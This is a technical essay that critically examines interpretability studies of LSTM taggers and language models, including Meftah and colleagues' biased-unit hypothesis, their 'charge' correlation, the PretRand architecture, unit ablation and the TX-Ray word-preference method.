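The apparent move from proper nouns to capitalised words thus comes largely from the change of corpus, and may not be a move at all. The news list contains "Attorney", "Fireman" and "Union", ordinary words that newspapers capitalise when they are part of a name, as in "Attorney General". Nearly every capitalised word in the middle of a news sentence is a proper noun or part of one, so a unit that responds to capitals would have much the same list as a unit that responds to proper nouns. Only text that breaks this convention can distinguish the two. The tweets break it, and the unit's responses to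 them at epoch 0 suggest that it had been responding at least partly to capitals all along.

Even this reading is uncertain, for two reasons. First, "Man" or "Wife" could be part of a title in those tweets, in which case annotators may have tagged it as a proper noun. Second, the held-out news contains 131,768 words and the held-out TweeBank tweets only 11,742, so ten words make up a share of the tweets about eleven times as large as of the news. The tweet list therefore reaches further down the unit's range, where less typical words are more likely to appear.

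The figure does show that the unit's most extreme words hardly changed after repeated training on nearly 25,000 words of tweets, as Meftah and colleagues' notion of a biased unit would predict. To find out whether this holds across the layer, they correlated every unit's activations before and after fine-tuning, a measure they call charge. But the figure has no column for the fine-tuned tagger reading news, so it doesn't show whether the unit still responded to "George" and "Washington" as before.

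A persistent response to capitals is also not harmful in itself. Most words on the last list are names, which the response helps to tag correctly. It would hurt only on words like "Man", and only if the rest of the tagger did not correct for it.

### Units 37, 64 and 196

The longer study adds three units. One, like unit 169, is from the tagger fine-tuned on TweeBank, and the other two are from the tagger fine-tuned on ArK.

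Unit 37 responds to plural nouns such as "gazers" and "feminists" before and during fine-tuning on TweeBank. It also responds to a word that Meftah and colleagues spell "slangs" in their text and "stangs" in their list of tagging errors. The annotators had tagged this word as a proper noun, perhaps because it was short for "Mustangs", but the fine-tuned tagger tagged it as a common noun. Meftah and colleagues attribute the unit's response to the final "s" and suggest that this response might explain the error.

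Unit 64 responds to plural proper nouns, such as "Koreans" and "Europeans" in news and "Titans" and "Patriots" in ArK. ArK has a special tag for possessive proper nouns, as in "Jay's mum". Tweets often omit the apostrophe, as in "Fergusons house", which makes the possessive look like a plural. The unit also responds to these words, such as "Timbers" written for "Timber's".

The tagger's structure suggests one reason a unit could fail to distinguish the two. In "Fergusons house", the clue that "Fergusons" is possessive comes from the next word. Units that process the text from left to right compute their values at "Fergusons" before they receive "house". If unit 64 is one of them, no amount of training would let it use the clue. Units that process the text from right to left could use it, and the output layer receives values from both kinds of unit.

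Unit 196 responds to contractions with an apostrophe, whatever their tag. ArK puts "i'm", "i'll" and "it's" in a class for a pronoun or noun joined to a verb, but tags "can't" and "don't" as verbs. Contractions are difficult for the pretrained tagger partly because the Penn Treebank splits "don't" into "do" and "n't" and tags each piece, whereas ArK keeps the word whole. The tagger therefore had little opportunity to learn how to tag a whole contraction.

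Each of the four units appears to follow a feature of spelling: a capital letter, a final "s" or an apostrophe. In news these features are reliable signs of certain tags. In tweets they are less reliable, because people capitalise for emphasis and leave out apostrophes. Put formally, the probability of a tag given the spelling differs between the two kinds of text:

$$P_{\text{news}}(\text{proper noun} \mid \text{capital}) > P_{\text{tweets}}(\text{proper noun} \mid \text{capital}).$$

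A tagger that carries the left-hand probability over to tweets will label too many words as proper nouns. Meftah and colleagues cite earlier research that found such differences are the main cause of negative transfer.

### Corrected and falsified words

Negative transfer usually means that a pretrained model does worse on the target task than a model trained from scratch. By that definition there was none here, since fine-tuning helped on every dataset. Meftah, Semmar and colleagues (2021), in *On the Hidden Negative Transfer in Sequential Transfer Learning for Domain Adaptation*, looked beneath the overall gain and compared the two taggers word by word. Let $N$ be the number of words in the held-out set. $N_{\text{corrected}}$ counts the words that the tagger trained from scratch gets wrong and the fine-tuned tagger gets right, and $N_{\text{falsified}}$ counts the reverse. Positive transfer,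 hidden negative transfer and the gain are then

$$PT = \frac{N_{\text{corrected}}}{N}, \qquad NT = \frac{N_{\text{falsified}}}{N}, \qquad G = PT - NT.$$

Words that both taggers get right, or that both get wrong, affect the two accuracies equally. $G$ is therefore exactly the difference in accuracy.

On TChunk, fine-tuning corrected about 4.7% of the predictions and falsified about 1.7%, a net gain of about 3 points. In TChunk's held-out set of 2,242 words, that is roughly 105 words corrected and 38 falsified. Positive transfer was larger than negative transfer on all five datasets, but each had some falsified words.

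The 38 words can't all be blamed on pretraining, because any two taggers that start from different random weights will each get some words right that the other gets wrong. Meftah and colleagues do not report how many words one tagger trained from scratch "falsifies" relative to another, which would be the natural baseline. Their other results suggest that this number isn't negligible. Averaging two taggers' predictions can only help if the predictions differ, and averaging those of two taggers trained from scratch raised accuracy from 86.82% to 88.98% on TPoS and from 85.96% to 86.72% on TChunk.

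A second experiment by Meftah and colleagues provides stronger evidence that pretraining is responsible for the falsified words. They saved the news tagger at different epochs of its pretraining, fine-tuned each version on tweets, and measured both kinds of transfer. With longer pretraining, fine-tuning corrected more words but also falsified more. Chance disagreement would not explain the increase. If longer pretraining simply made the final tagger better, the share of falsified words should have fallen.

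On TweeBank and ArK, hidden negative transfer rose rapidly in the last epochs of pretraining, while on TPoS it stayed almost level. Meftah and colleagues suggest that the weights may become specialised to the news corpus's tags late in pretraining. TPoS uses the same Penn Treebank tags as the news corpus, whereas TweeBank and ArK have their own.

If that is right, spelling is a weaker explanation for the late rise on the other two datasets. TPoS also consists of tweets, with the same stray capitals and missing apostrophes, so units tuned to news spelling should cause problems there too. The rise would then need another cause, such as the mismatch in tags. With only three part-of-speech datasets, which also differ in size and in the tweets they contain, the experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

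### The mistakes and their connection to the units

Meftah and colleagues sorted examples of falsified words into four kinds. In each case below, the tagger trained from scratch chose the correct tag:

| Kind of word | Example | Correct tag | Fine-tuned tagger's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital first letter | Charity | common noun | proper noun |
| Capital first letter | Angry | adjective | proper noun |
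| Contraction | 's, short for "is" | verb | possessive ending |
| Contraction | wont | modal verb | other present-tense verb |
| Abbreviation | 2, for "to" | preposition | numeral |
| Abbreviation | nvr, for "never" | adverb | verb |
| Misspelling | awsome | adjective | interjection |
| Misspelling | bout, for "about" | preposition | verb |

The taggers for names made a related mistake with capitalised words, labelling "Hey" and "Father" as people. Some examples fit none of the four kinds, such as "Mum" tagged as an interjection.

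Meftah and colleagues don't report counts, so we can't tell which kind of mistake was most common. They do write that the tagger wrongly labelled most words with a capital first letter as proper nouns. They presumably mean most of the capitalised words among the mistakes, since the fine-tuned tagger was right on more than 93% of all words in TweeBank.

Meftah and colleagues write only that unit 169's behaviour "may explain" the frequent errors on capitalised words and that unit 37's "might explain" the error on "stangs". They also say that they chose interesting units to display and found many others that they could not interpret. The four units come from two fine-tuned taggers with 200 units each, so we cannot tell from them how common biased units are or how much such units contribute to the errors.

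The example errors only partly match the words that the units respond to. "Stangs" fits well, since a unit for plural nouns responded to it and the tagger called it a common noun. "Night" and "Angry", the two capitalised words among the TweeBank examples, are the kind of error that unit 169 would make more likely, but neither is on any of the units' lists. "Man" and "Wife" are on unit 169's lists, but nothing indicates that the tagger got them wrong. "Father" is both on a list and among the errors, but the error comes from WNUT, the named-entity dataset, and so from a different tagger.

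The ArK examples fit less well. If unit 64 led the tagger to mistake possessive names for plural ones, the wrong tag should be "proper noun", but in the one printed example the tagger labelled "Titans" a common noun. Unit 196 groups "i'm" with "don't", so the tagger should be expected to call "I'M" a verb, but it chose the tag for emoticons. These are single examples, and a tagger combines many units, so they do not rule out an influence. They show, however, that a plausible description of a unit is a poor guide to the particular mistake the tagger will make. The study identifies no corresponding unit for the abbreviations and misspellings.

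A more direct check was within reach. The output layer computes the score of tag $c$ as a weighted sum of the 200 unit values,

$$s_c = b_c + \sum_{j=1}^{200} w_{cj} h_j,$$

so the contribution of unit $j$ is simply $w_{cj} h_j$. Suppose that unit 169 has the value −0.9 at "Angry" and a weight of −2 for the proper-noun tag. It then adds 1.8 to the score of that tag. If the tag won by less than that, setting the unit to zero would have removed its lead, at least before counting the unit's effect on the scores of other tags. Meftah and colleagues do not report such a calculation for any of the falsified words.

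The formula also shows why a unit's response can persist without causing an error. The weights $w_{cj}$ start out random and are trained only on tweets. If capitals are a poor sign of a proper noun in the tweets, training can reduce unit 169's weight for that tag or make the tagger rely more on other units. The fine-tuned tagger still made such mistakes, which suggests that this correction was incomplete, but the amount of training data or the word vectors could just as easily be the cause as the biased units.

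Meftah and colleagues responded to the problem by adding untrained units to the pretrained tagger. As future work, they also proposed automatically identifying the most biased units and removing them before fine-tuning. That experiment would test the conjecture more directly than the lists do. If biased units cause the falsified predictions, removing them should reduce the errors on words like "Charity" and "Angry" more than removing the same number of random units would.

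## Correlating units before and after fine-tuning, and adding untrained units

Lists for four hand-picked units cannot describe a whole layer, so Meftah and colleagues also correlated every unit's activations before and after fine-tuning. The correlations were mostly high, and they concluded that pretrained units are generally biased. They then added untrained units to the tagger, expecting these to learn what the old units could not. The enlarged tagger made up to 28% fewer mistakes than one fine-tuned in the ordinary way, but bias in the old units is only one possible reason for the improvement.

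### How charge works

Let $h^{\text{before}}_{ij}$ and $h^{\text{after}}_{ij}$ be the activations of unit $j$ on word $i$ before and after fine-tuning, for the same $N$ held-out tweet words. The Pearson correlation between unit $j$ after fine-tuning and unit $t$ before it is

$$c_{jt} = \frac{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \left(h^{\text{after}}_{ij} - \mu^{\text{after}}_j\right)\left(h^{\text{before}}_{it} - \mu^{\text{before}}_t\right)}{\sigma^{\text{after}}_j \, \sigma^{\text{before}}_t},$$

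where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are each unit's mean and standard deviation over the words. The 200 units give a table of 200 by 200 correlations. The entries on its diagonal, $c_{jj}$, compare each unit with itself, and Meftah and colleagues call $c_{jj}$ the unit's charge. A charge of 1 means that the new activations are the old ones stretched or shifted by a fixed amount, and a charge of 0 means that the two have no linear relation.

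They published the table as an image in which brighter squares mean higher correlations. The 2019 image for TweeBank and the 2021 images for ArK, TChunk and WNUT all have a bright diagonal. According to the 2019 text, every unit correlates more strongly with its former self than with any other unit. A unit with a charge of only 0.5 could fit that description if its other correlations were lower. According to the 2021 text, most units also have a high charge. Neither text gives an average, a range or the charge of any particular unit, including unit 169, which responds to capitalised words.

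A bright diagonal is expected, because fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights and each unit's correlation with its pretrained version therefore starts at exactly 1. The informative quantity is how far that correlation falls. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) correlates the importance of units, not their activations, across the training stages of two models that send each word through a few of many sub-networks. From the base model to the first fine-tuned version, the median correlation was 0.97 in one model and 0.85 in the other. Both could be called "high", but they describe rather different amounts of change, so it helps to report the numbers.

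### Charge and word lists measure different things

A top-10 list depends on ten words, while charge depends on all of them. Consider a unit whose activations on 10,000 words have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.3, with a value of 0.9 on each of its ten highest words. Suppose that fine-tuning raises ten other words from 0 to 0.95 and changes nothing else. Those ten words now make up the entire list. They add about $10 \times 0.95^2 / 10{,}000 \approx 0.0009$ to the variance, which was 0.09, and leave the covariance with the old activations at 0.09. The charge is therefore

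$$c_{jj} \approx \frac{0.09}{0.3 \times \sqrt{0.0909}} \approx 0.995.$$

Conversely, the list can stay the same while the charge drops to about 0.01, if the original ten words stay at 0.9 and fine-tuning shuffles the other 9,990 values at random.

Charge is no better than the lists at detecting a change of scale: if fine-tuning halves every activation, the charge is still 1.

Charge barely changes when a unit's response to a few words changes. This is a problem for the argument about bias, because the supposed harm involves only a few words. If unit 169 stopped responding to "Man" and "Father" but still responded to names, it would lose the misleading part of its response and keep the useful part, and its charge would still be close to 1. A high charge therefore doesn't rule out a successful correction.

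### Harmful bias or useful knowledge

Meftah and colleagues hypothesise that a high charge entails high bias, and then treat the bright diagonal as confirmation that the units are biased. The correlations support only the claim that the units changed little. Whether that is harmful depends on what the units do. A unit that recognises determiners should keep a charge near 1, since "the" is a determiner in both news and tweets. They acknowledge in their conclusion that some of the preserved information helps with tweets and some hurts.

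Units in the frozen taggers have a charge of exactly 1. On ArK, the fine-tuned tagger beat the frozen one by 6.8 points even though its own diagonal stayed bright. Changes too small to dim the diagonal can evidently improve a tagger a great deal, so a high charge does not mean that a tagger has failed to adapt.

Studies of larger models have found similar stability and often describe it as beneficial. *Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs* (2025) reports only small changes in activation patterns in three families of language models, and presents this as a sign that the pretrained units remain largely reusable.

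Meftah and colleagues cite one such study, *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?* (Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues, 2020), as confirmation of their own result. Merchant and colleagues took BERT, a 12-layer transformer trained to fill in missing words in books and Wikipedia, and fine-tuned it separately to judge whether one sentence follows from another, to find answers to questions in a passage, and to parse sentences. Probing classifiers recovered nearly as much linguistic information after fine-tuning as before. For parts of speech, the probe scored 97.53 before fine-tuning, at most 1.52 points lower afterwards, and 13.61 points lower on an untrained BERT.

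Merchant and colleagues used representational similarity analysis to measure change without labels. They took 5,000 words in context and computed the cosine similarity between the hidden vectors of every pair, once in the original model and once in the fine-tuned one. A layer's score is the correlation between the two sets of similarities. For the first task, the second-to-last layer still scored 0.84. Fine-tuning on parsing changed more of the model, from about the fourth or fifth layer upwards. Freezing layers during fine-tuning gave consistent results, since performance on the first task dropped little unless they froze the last two layers.

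They called fine-tuning a "conservative process", the phrase Meftah and colleagues quote. However, their method compares whole layers. If fine-tuning only reordered all the units in a layer, every cosine similarity would stay the same and the layer would score a perfect 1, even though the units' charges could fall to around 0. The study supports the idea that fine-tuning preserves a lot, but it provides little evidence about single units.

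Merchant and colleagues did not regard preservation as mainly a fault either. They emphasised that BERT had not forgotten its linguistic knowledge, though they also saw room to improve transfer by using more of the model's capacity. Zhou and Srikumar (2021) found in *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT* that fine-tuning moves examples with different labels further apart while largely preserving their overall arrangement, so even a modest adjustment can be useful.

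Merchant and colleagues found that BERT's representations changed much more on text from the fine-tuning task than on Wikipedia sentences. *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025) describes the same pattern in Gemma-2-9B, whose original and instruction-tuned versions had similar activations on web text but different ones in later layers on instructions. If LSTM taggers behave the same way, charge should reveal more change when measured on tweets than on news, so the bright diagonal on tweets is somewhat stronger evidence of stability than it would be on news.

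### PretRand: adding a branch of untrained units

If pretrained units handle the patterns of tweets poorly because of what they learned from news, units not trained on news should do better. Meftah and colleagues used this idea to build a tagger called PretRand ("pretrained and random"). It keeps the pretrained bidirectional LSTM, which has 200 units, and adds a second one, usually the same size, whose weights start out random. Both receive the same word vectors, and each has its own output layer. The tagger adds the two sets of scores and chooses the tag with the highest total. The second branch increases the number of weights by only about 2%, because most of the tagger's weights are in the word vectors.

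This simple version worked less well than they had hoped. By the end of training, the output weights of the new branch were still bunched close to zero, and the old branch did nearly all the work. The way the tagger learns explains why. For the standard training error $L$ that they used, the gradient for the weight from unit $j$ to tag $c$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_{cj}} = (p_c - y_c)\, h_j,$$

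where $p_c$ is the probability that the tagger assigns to the tag, and $y_c$ is 1 for the correct tag and 0 for the others. Both branches share the factor $p_c - y_c$. The pretrained units have strong activations from the start, so their weights learn quickly, whereas the untrained units respond weakly and learn slowly. Once the old branch has brought the probabilities close to the correct answers, the shared factor shrinks, and the new branch has little left to learn from.

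Meftah and colleagues made three changes to keep the new branch in play. They divided each branch's vector of scores by its length, so that neither could outweigh the other merely by producing larger numbers. They trained the new branch alone for a while, with the old one frozen, before training the two together. Finally, they gave each branch a learnable weight for every tag, so that the tagger could rely on the old branch for some tags and on the new one for others. With $\hat{y}^p$ and $\hat{y}^r$ for the scores of the pretrained and random branches, the final scores are

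$$\hat{y} = u \odot \frac{\hat{y}^p}{\|\hat{y}^p\|_2} + v \odot \frac{\hat{y}^r}{\|\hat{y}^r\|_2},$$

where the weights in $u$ and $v$ all start at 1.

### Accuracy and the control models

The 2021 study compares PretRand with several alternatives, including "Stripped PretRand", which has two branches but none of the three changes, and ensembles that average the predictions of two separately trained taggers.

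| Test accuracy (%) | TPoS | ArK | TweeBank | TChunk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch, 200 units | 86.82 | 91.10 | 91.66 | 85.96 |
| From scratch, 400 units | 86.61 | 91.31 | 91.81 | 87.11 |
| Ensemble of two from scratch | 88.98 | 91.45 | 92.26 | 86.72 |
| Ensemble of fine-tuned and from scratch | 88.74 | 91.67 | 93.06 | 88.78 |
| Fine-tuned | 89.57 | 92.09 | 93.23 | 88.86 |
| Stripped PretRand | 90.54 | 92.19 | 93.28 | 88.66 |
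| PretRand | 91.27 | 93.81 | 95.11 | 89.95 |

PretRand scored 1.1 to 1.9 points higher than fine-tuning on these four datasets. It also improved name recognition and the detailed grammatical tagging of Serbian, Slovene and Croatian social media posts, where the gains ranged from 0.6 to 1.4 points.

Neither model size alone nor access to units unbiased by news tagging is enough to explain the benefit of adding untrained units. Doubling the units of a tagger trained from scratch added at most 1.2 points and slightly lowered accuracy on TPoS. Averaging a fine-tuned tagger with one trained from scratch, which had never been exposed to news tagging, gave lower accuracy than fine-tuning alone on all four datasets.

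The comparison lacks a tagger with 400 units all pretrained on news, which would have as many units as PretRand. If it performed as well as PretRand, the gain would come from having more units to fine-tune, whether or not they were pretrained.

This alternative has support from computer vision. In *Growing a Brain*, Wang, Ramanan and Hebert (2019) fine-tuned an object-recognition network to recognise 397 kinds of scene. Adding 2,048 untrained units to a layer of 4,096 raised accuracy from 55.93% to 58.95%. Wang and colleagues too had to rescale the activations of the old and new units so that both could learn at a similar pace, and Meftah and colleagues cite them for the problem of old units overpowering new ones. But *Growing a Brain* argues that a network of fixed size has too little capacity for a new task, not that its old units are biased.

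They also found that the old units needed to keep learning. Training only the new units and the output layer gave 56.81%, about two points less than training the whole network. They think new units help guide how old ones adapt. PretRand might work the same way. One way to test this would be to compare the charges of its pretrained units with those in the ordinary fine-tuned tagger, but neither PretRand study reports this comparison.

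### The effect of each component

Meftah and colleagues removed the three changes one after another. Removing the tag weights lowered accuracy on TweeBank from 95.11% to 94.71%. Also removing the separate early training lowered it to 94.26%, and removing normalisation as well lowered it to 93.28%, almost the same as fine-tuning. The benefit of the separate early training was the least consistent of the three, since removing it raised accuracy on ArK from 93.41% to 93.56%.

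Stripped PretRand has the same 200 untrained units as the full version, but it clearly beat fine-tuning on only two of the eight datasets and did slightly worse on three. Most of the gain therefore depends on how the two branches learn together. This is consistent with the bias explanation, because untrained units can't help if the pretrained ones dominate them.

Normalisation might also help for a reason unrelated to bias. Without the tag weights, the final scores are the sum of two vectors of length 1. TweeBank has 17 tags, so by the formula above the tagger could never give the correct tag a probability above about 33%. Even when it chooses the right tag, a sizeable error remains, so both branches continue to learn from words that an ordinary tagger would already predict confidently. This could improve the old units as well as the new ones. The controls do not include a fine-tuned tagger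 with normalised scores and no extra units, which would test this possibility.

Two other results fit more than one explanation. The advantage over fine-tuning grew with the number of training tweets. Meftah and colleagues attribute this to the new units needing enough examples to become useful, but extra capacity would also help more with more data. On TweeBank, the 2019 version of PretRand outperformed fine-tuning on every tag. If a few misleading spellings were the problem, one would expect the benefit to be concentrated in the tags they affect. The learned tag weights might show where the tagger relied on the new branch, but the studies do not report them.

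The effect on falsified words, which a tagger trained from scratch gets right and a pretrained one gets wrong, is the most relevant to the original complaint. Compared with fine-tuning, PretRand lowered the share of falsified words by about 0.94 percentage points on average and raised the share of corrected words by about 0.45 points. Roughly two thirds of the net gain of about 1.39 points comes from avoiding errors that the tagger trained from scratch did not make.

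The bias explanation predicts this reduction, but part of it would probably occur anyway. A more accurate tagger makes fewer errors of most kinds, including on words that another tagger gets right. PretRand also contains a branch that starts from random weights and learns only from tweets, so it may well agree more often with a tagger trained that way.

### Unit 99 and the "unique" units

Meftah and colleagues also examined what the new units had learned. TweeBank splits "gonna" into "gon", tagged as a verb, and "na", tagged as a particle. Unit 99 of the random branch responded strongly to "na", "ta" and "n't". They report finding no unit in the ordinary fine-tuned tagger that responded to the same pattern.

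This is the study's best example of an untrained unit learning something useful for tweets. It is less clear that bias had stopped the old units from learning it. One of the three pieces, "n't", is also common in the news corpus. The ordinary tagger could have recognised "na" through several units together, even though none of them had it at the top of its list. The study does not report whether that tagger got "na" wrong.

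Unit 99 was one of 75 random units, 37.5% of the 200, that had a correlation below 0.4 with the pretrained ones. Meftah and colleagues called these units unique. The other 125 were at least moderately similar to some pretrained unit, so a large part of the new branch may have learned things the old one already contained.

A low correlation with each pretrained unit does not make a unit's information new, either. Suppose a random unit's activation is the sum of the activations of nine pretrained units, which have equal variance and are uncorrelated with one another. Its correlation with each of them is $1/\sqrt{9} \approx 0.33$, so it would count as unique, although the old branch already holds everything it encodes. A unit that responds to nothing in particular would also count as unique. If the threshold applies to signed correlations, so would a unit whose activation is the negative of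 a pretrained unit's, because their correlation is −1. It would help to know how many units fall below 0.4 when comparing two taggers trained separately on the same tweets.

### What removing units can show

PretRand adds units and leaves the supposedly biased ones in place. Its success shows that ordinary fine-tuning of 200 pretrained units was not the best way to use the tweets. It does not show that any particular unit caused an error, because testing that requires switching units off.

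Xin, Lin and Yu (2019), in *What Part of the Neural Network Does This?*, did this with an LSTM that recognises names in news. It had 50 units, read only from left to right, and chose among nine labels, such as "first word of a person's name" or "not part of a name". For each unit $i$ and label $j$, they calculated the unit's contribution to the label's score, $u_{ij} = W_{ij} h_i$, at every word. They then defined the unit's sensitivity to the label as

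$$s_{ij} = \mathbb{E}\left[u_{ij} \mid \text{prediction} = j\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[u_{ij} \mid \text{prediction} \neq j\right],$$

which is its average contribution where the model chooses that label minus its average contribution elsewhere. Some units were sensitive to one label, some to several and some to none.

Next they ranked the units for a label using one set of text, then set them to zero one at a time in that order and measured accuracy on another set. Accuracy on the chosen label fell much faster than on the others, while overall accuracy hardly changed. Unit 38 ranked high for two labels, the first word of a place name and a later word of an organisation's name. Setting it to zero lowered accuracy on both.

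By definition, removing a unit that adds a lot to a label's score must lower that score. But the experiment also shows that the drop is large enough to change predictions on new text, and that removing the unit mainly affects the expected labels. A word list or a high charge can't establish either result.

The same method would suit the tagger fine-tuned on tweets. Researchers could zero the units most sensitive to the proper-noun tag one at a time, and count both the capitalised ordinary words that the tagger now gets right and the real names that it now misses. Xin and colleagues looked for damage, but if the bias explanation is right, removing units should improve tagging of certain words. If high charge indicates harmful bias, removing the high-charge units should fix more errors per name lost than removing the low-charge ones. If the units have mostly kept useful knowledge, the lost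 names should outnumber the fixed errors.

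## TX-Ray: word preferences from encyclopedia text to film reviews

Readers of Meftah and colleagues' figures have to compare columns by eye to see how far a unit's word list has changed. In *TX-Ray*, Rethmeier, Saxena and Augenstein (2020) turned each unit's list into a probability distribution, so that one number could describe the change. They followed an LSTM language model as it learned to predict Wikipedia text, as it processed film reviews with its weights unchanged, and as it was fine-tuned to classify whether reviews were favourable. They then removed groups of units and measured the effect on the classifier, a test missing from the studies of the news tagger.

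After fine-tuning, the highest activations came from about half of the layer's 1,500 units, and removing the other half improved the classifier. The descriptions of individual units are weaker evidence because TX-Ray assigns each word only to the most active unit, so a unit can gain or lose words even if its own activations have not changed.

### From activations to preferred words

Erhan and colleagues had trouble combining the images that activate a unit most into one description. Rethmeier and colleagues point out that this is easier with words, because the same word occurs many times and its activations can simply go into an average. Their procedure has three steps:

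1. Run the model over a corpus. At each word, find the unit with the highest activation in the layer and record the word, the unit and the activation. Ignore the other 1,499 units.
2. For each unit $n$, gather all the words recorded with it. For each of these words $f$, average the recorded activations to get $\mu_{n,f}$.
3. Divide each average by the sum of the unit's averages, so that the results add up to 1:

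$$p_n(f) = \frac{\mu_{n,f}}{\sum_{f'} \mu_{n,f'}}.$$

The result is the unit's preference distribution. Suppose a unit is the most active one at "army" three times, with activations of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and at "war" once, with 0.8. Both words average 0.8, so the distribution is {army 0.5, war 0.5}. It depends only on the average activation for each word, not on how many times the unit was the most active one there. Rethmeier and colleagues use a separate quantity, the activation mass, for the sum of all the recorded activations, which is 3.2 in this example.

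A top-k list describes each unit separately, whereas TX-Ray assigns each word to the unit with the highest activation. *Understanding and Analyzing Model Robustness and Knowledge-Transfer in Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (Saxena, 2024), a master's thesis completed in 2020 by one of TX-Ray's developers, illustrates this with seven units and the sentence "What is your name?". One unit has an activation of 0.963 at "your", but the word is assigned to another unit with 0.985. At "is", the first unit has an activation of −0.999, the largest in magnitude of any unit, but it isn't assigned the word because the value is negative. Saxena classes this unit as "dead" because it never has the highest activation at any word.

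TX-Ray therefore misses half of what an LSTM unit can do. The sign of a unit's activation is arbitrary, yet reversing it could move hundreds of preferred words to other units and leave the original unit with none.

According to Saxena, the published *TX-Ray* results use only the highest activation because this reduced the computation and made it possible to treat the results as probabilities, which cannot be negative. The released code can also record every unit's activation at every word.

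### Measuring change

To compare a unit's distributions $p$ and $q$ at two stages, Rethmeier and colleagues use the Hellinger distance,

$$H(p, q) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}} \sqrt{\sum_f \left(\sqrt{p(f)} - \sqrt{q(f)}\right)^2}.$$

The sum runs over every word in either distribution, and a word that is missing from one of them has a probability of 0 there. The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no words in common. If {war 0.5, army 0.5} becomes {war 0.5, film 0.5}, "war" contributes nothing and the other two words contribute 0.5 each:

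$$H = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}} \sqrt{0 + 0.5 + 0.5} \approx 0.71.$$

The distance would also be 0.71 if "soldiers" had replaced "army", because the formula does not account for meaning. Rethmeier and colleagues note that neuroscientists had used the same distance to measure how cells in the prefrontal cortex of rats adapt as the rats learn a task.

TX-Ray also measures each unit's "length", the number of different words the unit prefers. A high number suggests a general unit, and a low number suggests a specialised one.

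Length has a large effect on the distance. If a unit prefers $n$ words equally and one of them is replaced by another, the distance is $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.1 for a unit with 100 words and 0.71 for a unit with two. A unit with one word before and one word after can only score 0 or 1, and a single occurrence of a rare word may determine which. Any ranking by distance will therefore tend to have short units at both ends. Rethmeier and colleagues warn against directly comparing distances between units of different lengths, and they plot distance against length for this reason. But they picked most of their examples from the ten highest and ten lowest distances, and several of those units have only one or two words.

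The distance also requires at least one word in each of the two distributions. Rethmeier and colleagues call a unit "shared" if it has preferred words at both stages, "avoided" if it has them only at the earlier stage, and "gained" if it has them only at the later stage. Only shared units have a distance, so an average distance leaves out the avoided and gained units.

### Pretraining on Wikipedia

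Rethmeier and colleagues trained an LSTM with a single layer of 1,500 units for 50 epochs to predict the next word in WikiText-2, which contains about two million words of Wikipedia articles. They chose an LSTM over a transformer because it needs less computation and, they argue, performs much better when the pretraining corpus is small. They saved the model after epochs 1, 48 and 49 and ran each version over the first 400,000 words of the same corpus.

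Epochs 1 and 48 shared 544 units with words, and epochs 48 and 49 shared 1,335. At least 1,335 of the 1,500 units therefore had words at epoch 48, and at most 165 had none. Even if all 165 had words at epoch 1, adding them to the 544 that had words at both epochs gives at most 709 units with words at epoch 1. Pretraining thus spread the highest activations over at least 626 more units.

The distances between epochs 48 and 49 were on average 99.92% smaller than those between epochs 1 and 48. This is mainly a sanity check on the distance measure, since the model had stopped improving by epoch 48 and one more epoch should change it far less than the previous 47 had.

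The reported list lengths are harder to accept. Rethmeier and colleagues report that shared units preferred about 945 different words on average at epoch 1 and about 525 at epoch 48. But each word of the text can add at most one entry to one unit's list, so 544 units could average 945 entries only if the model processed at least 514,000 words, and the paper reports 400,000. Either the model processed more text than reported or the averages count something else.

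Unit 296, one of the ten that changed most between epochs 1 and 48, preferred "condition" at epoch 1. At epochs 48 and 49 its words included "goals" and "he", and its distribution was almost the same at both. Unit 38, one of the ten that changed least, preferred only "with" at all three epochs. In a note beside these plots, Rethmeier, Augenstein and Saxena (2020) ask whether the random initial weights happened to suit such a unit (*Learning, evaluating and explaining (XAI) transferable text representations*, talk slides). But the model had already completed a full pass through the corpus by epoch 1, so the unit could have learned to prefer "with" by then.

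Rethmeier and colleagues also concluded that the model learned parts of speech early. They tagged each word automatically, calculated each tag's share of the total activation mass, and compared it with the tag's frequency in the corpus. The shares matched the frequencies well after epoch 1 and almost perfectly after epoch 49.

The match could arise without any knowledge of parts of speech. If $n_g$ words have tag $g$ and the highest activation at those words averages $m_g$, the tag's share of the activation mass is

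$$\frac{n_g m_g}{\sum_{g'} n_{g'} m_{g'}}.$$

If $m_g$ is about the same for every tag, it cancels, leaving the tag's frequency in the corpus. The highest of 1,500 activations could well be similar from word to word in any LSTM. The calculation also ignores which unit had the highest activation, so it would give the same result if one unit was the most active at every word. Running an untrained LSTM over the same text would show how much of the match training explains. Rethmeier and colleagues present their result as confirming earlier work by Saphra and Lopez, which reached the conclusion by a different method and does not depend on this comparison.

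### Film reviews without retraining

Next, Rethmeier and colleagues ran the pretrained model over IMDB film reviews, the collection on which Radford and colleagues had tested their sentiment unit. Of the 1,500 units, 1,323 (88.2%) had word preferences in both Wikipedia and the reviews. The team took this, and the small drop from 1,335, as a sign of broad transfer from Wikipedia to the reviews.

A unit can easily have preferred words in both corpora. Each corpus sample contained 400,000 words, an average of 267 per unit, and a unit needs to rank first on only one of them. The words it prefers in one corpus can be entirely different from those it prefers in the other. The count shows that no large part of the layer failed to rank first on any word in the film reviews, but it does not show that the units did anything useful with the reviews.

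The distances give more information about which words a unit responds to, but the weights were the same for both corpora, so the distances reflect differences between the texts. For example, a unit can't prefer a word that never occurs in a corpus. Two samples of Wikipedia would also produce some distance, especially for units with short lists, and Rethmeier and colleagues do not report how much.

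Unit 637 had one of the ten highest distances. Its plot contains only the words "unsatisfied", "fitted" and "suspense". Rethmeier and colleagues attribute its lack of transfer to overspecialisation, since the unit responded to so few words. But with a list this short, the whole distance could depend on whether a single rare word appeared in the sample.

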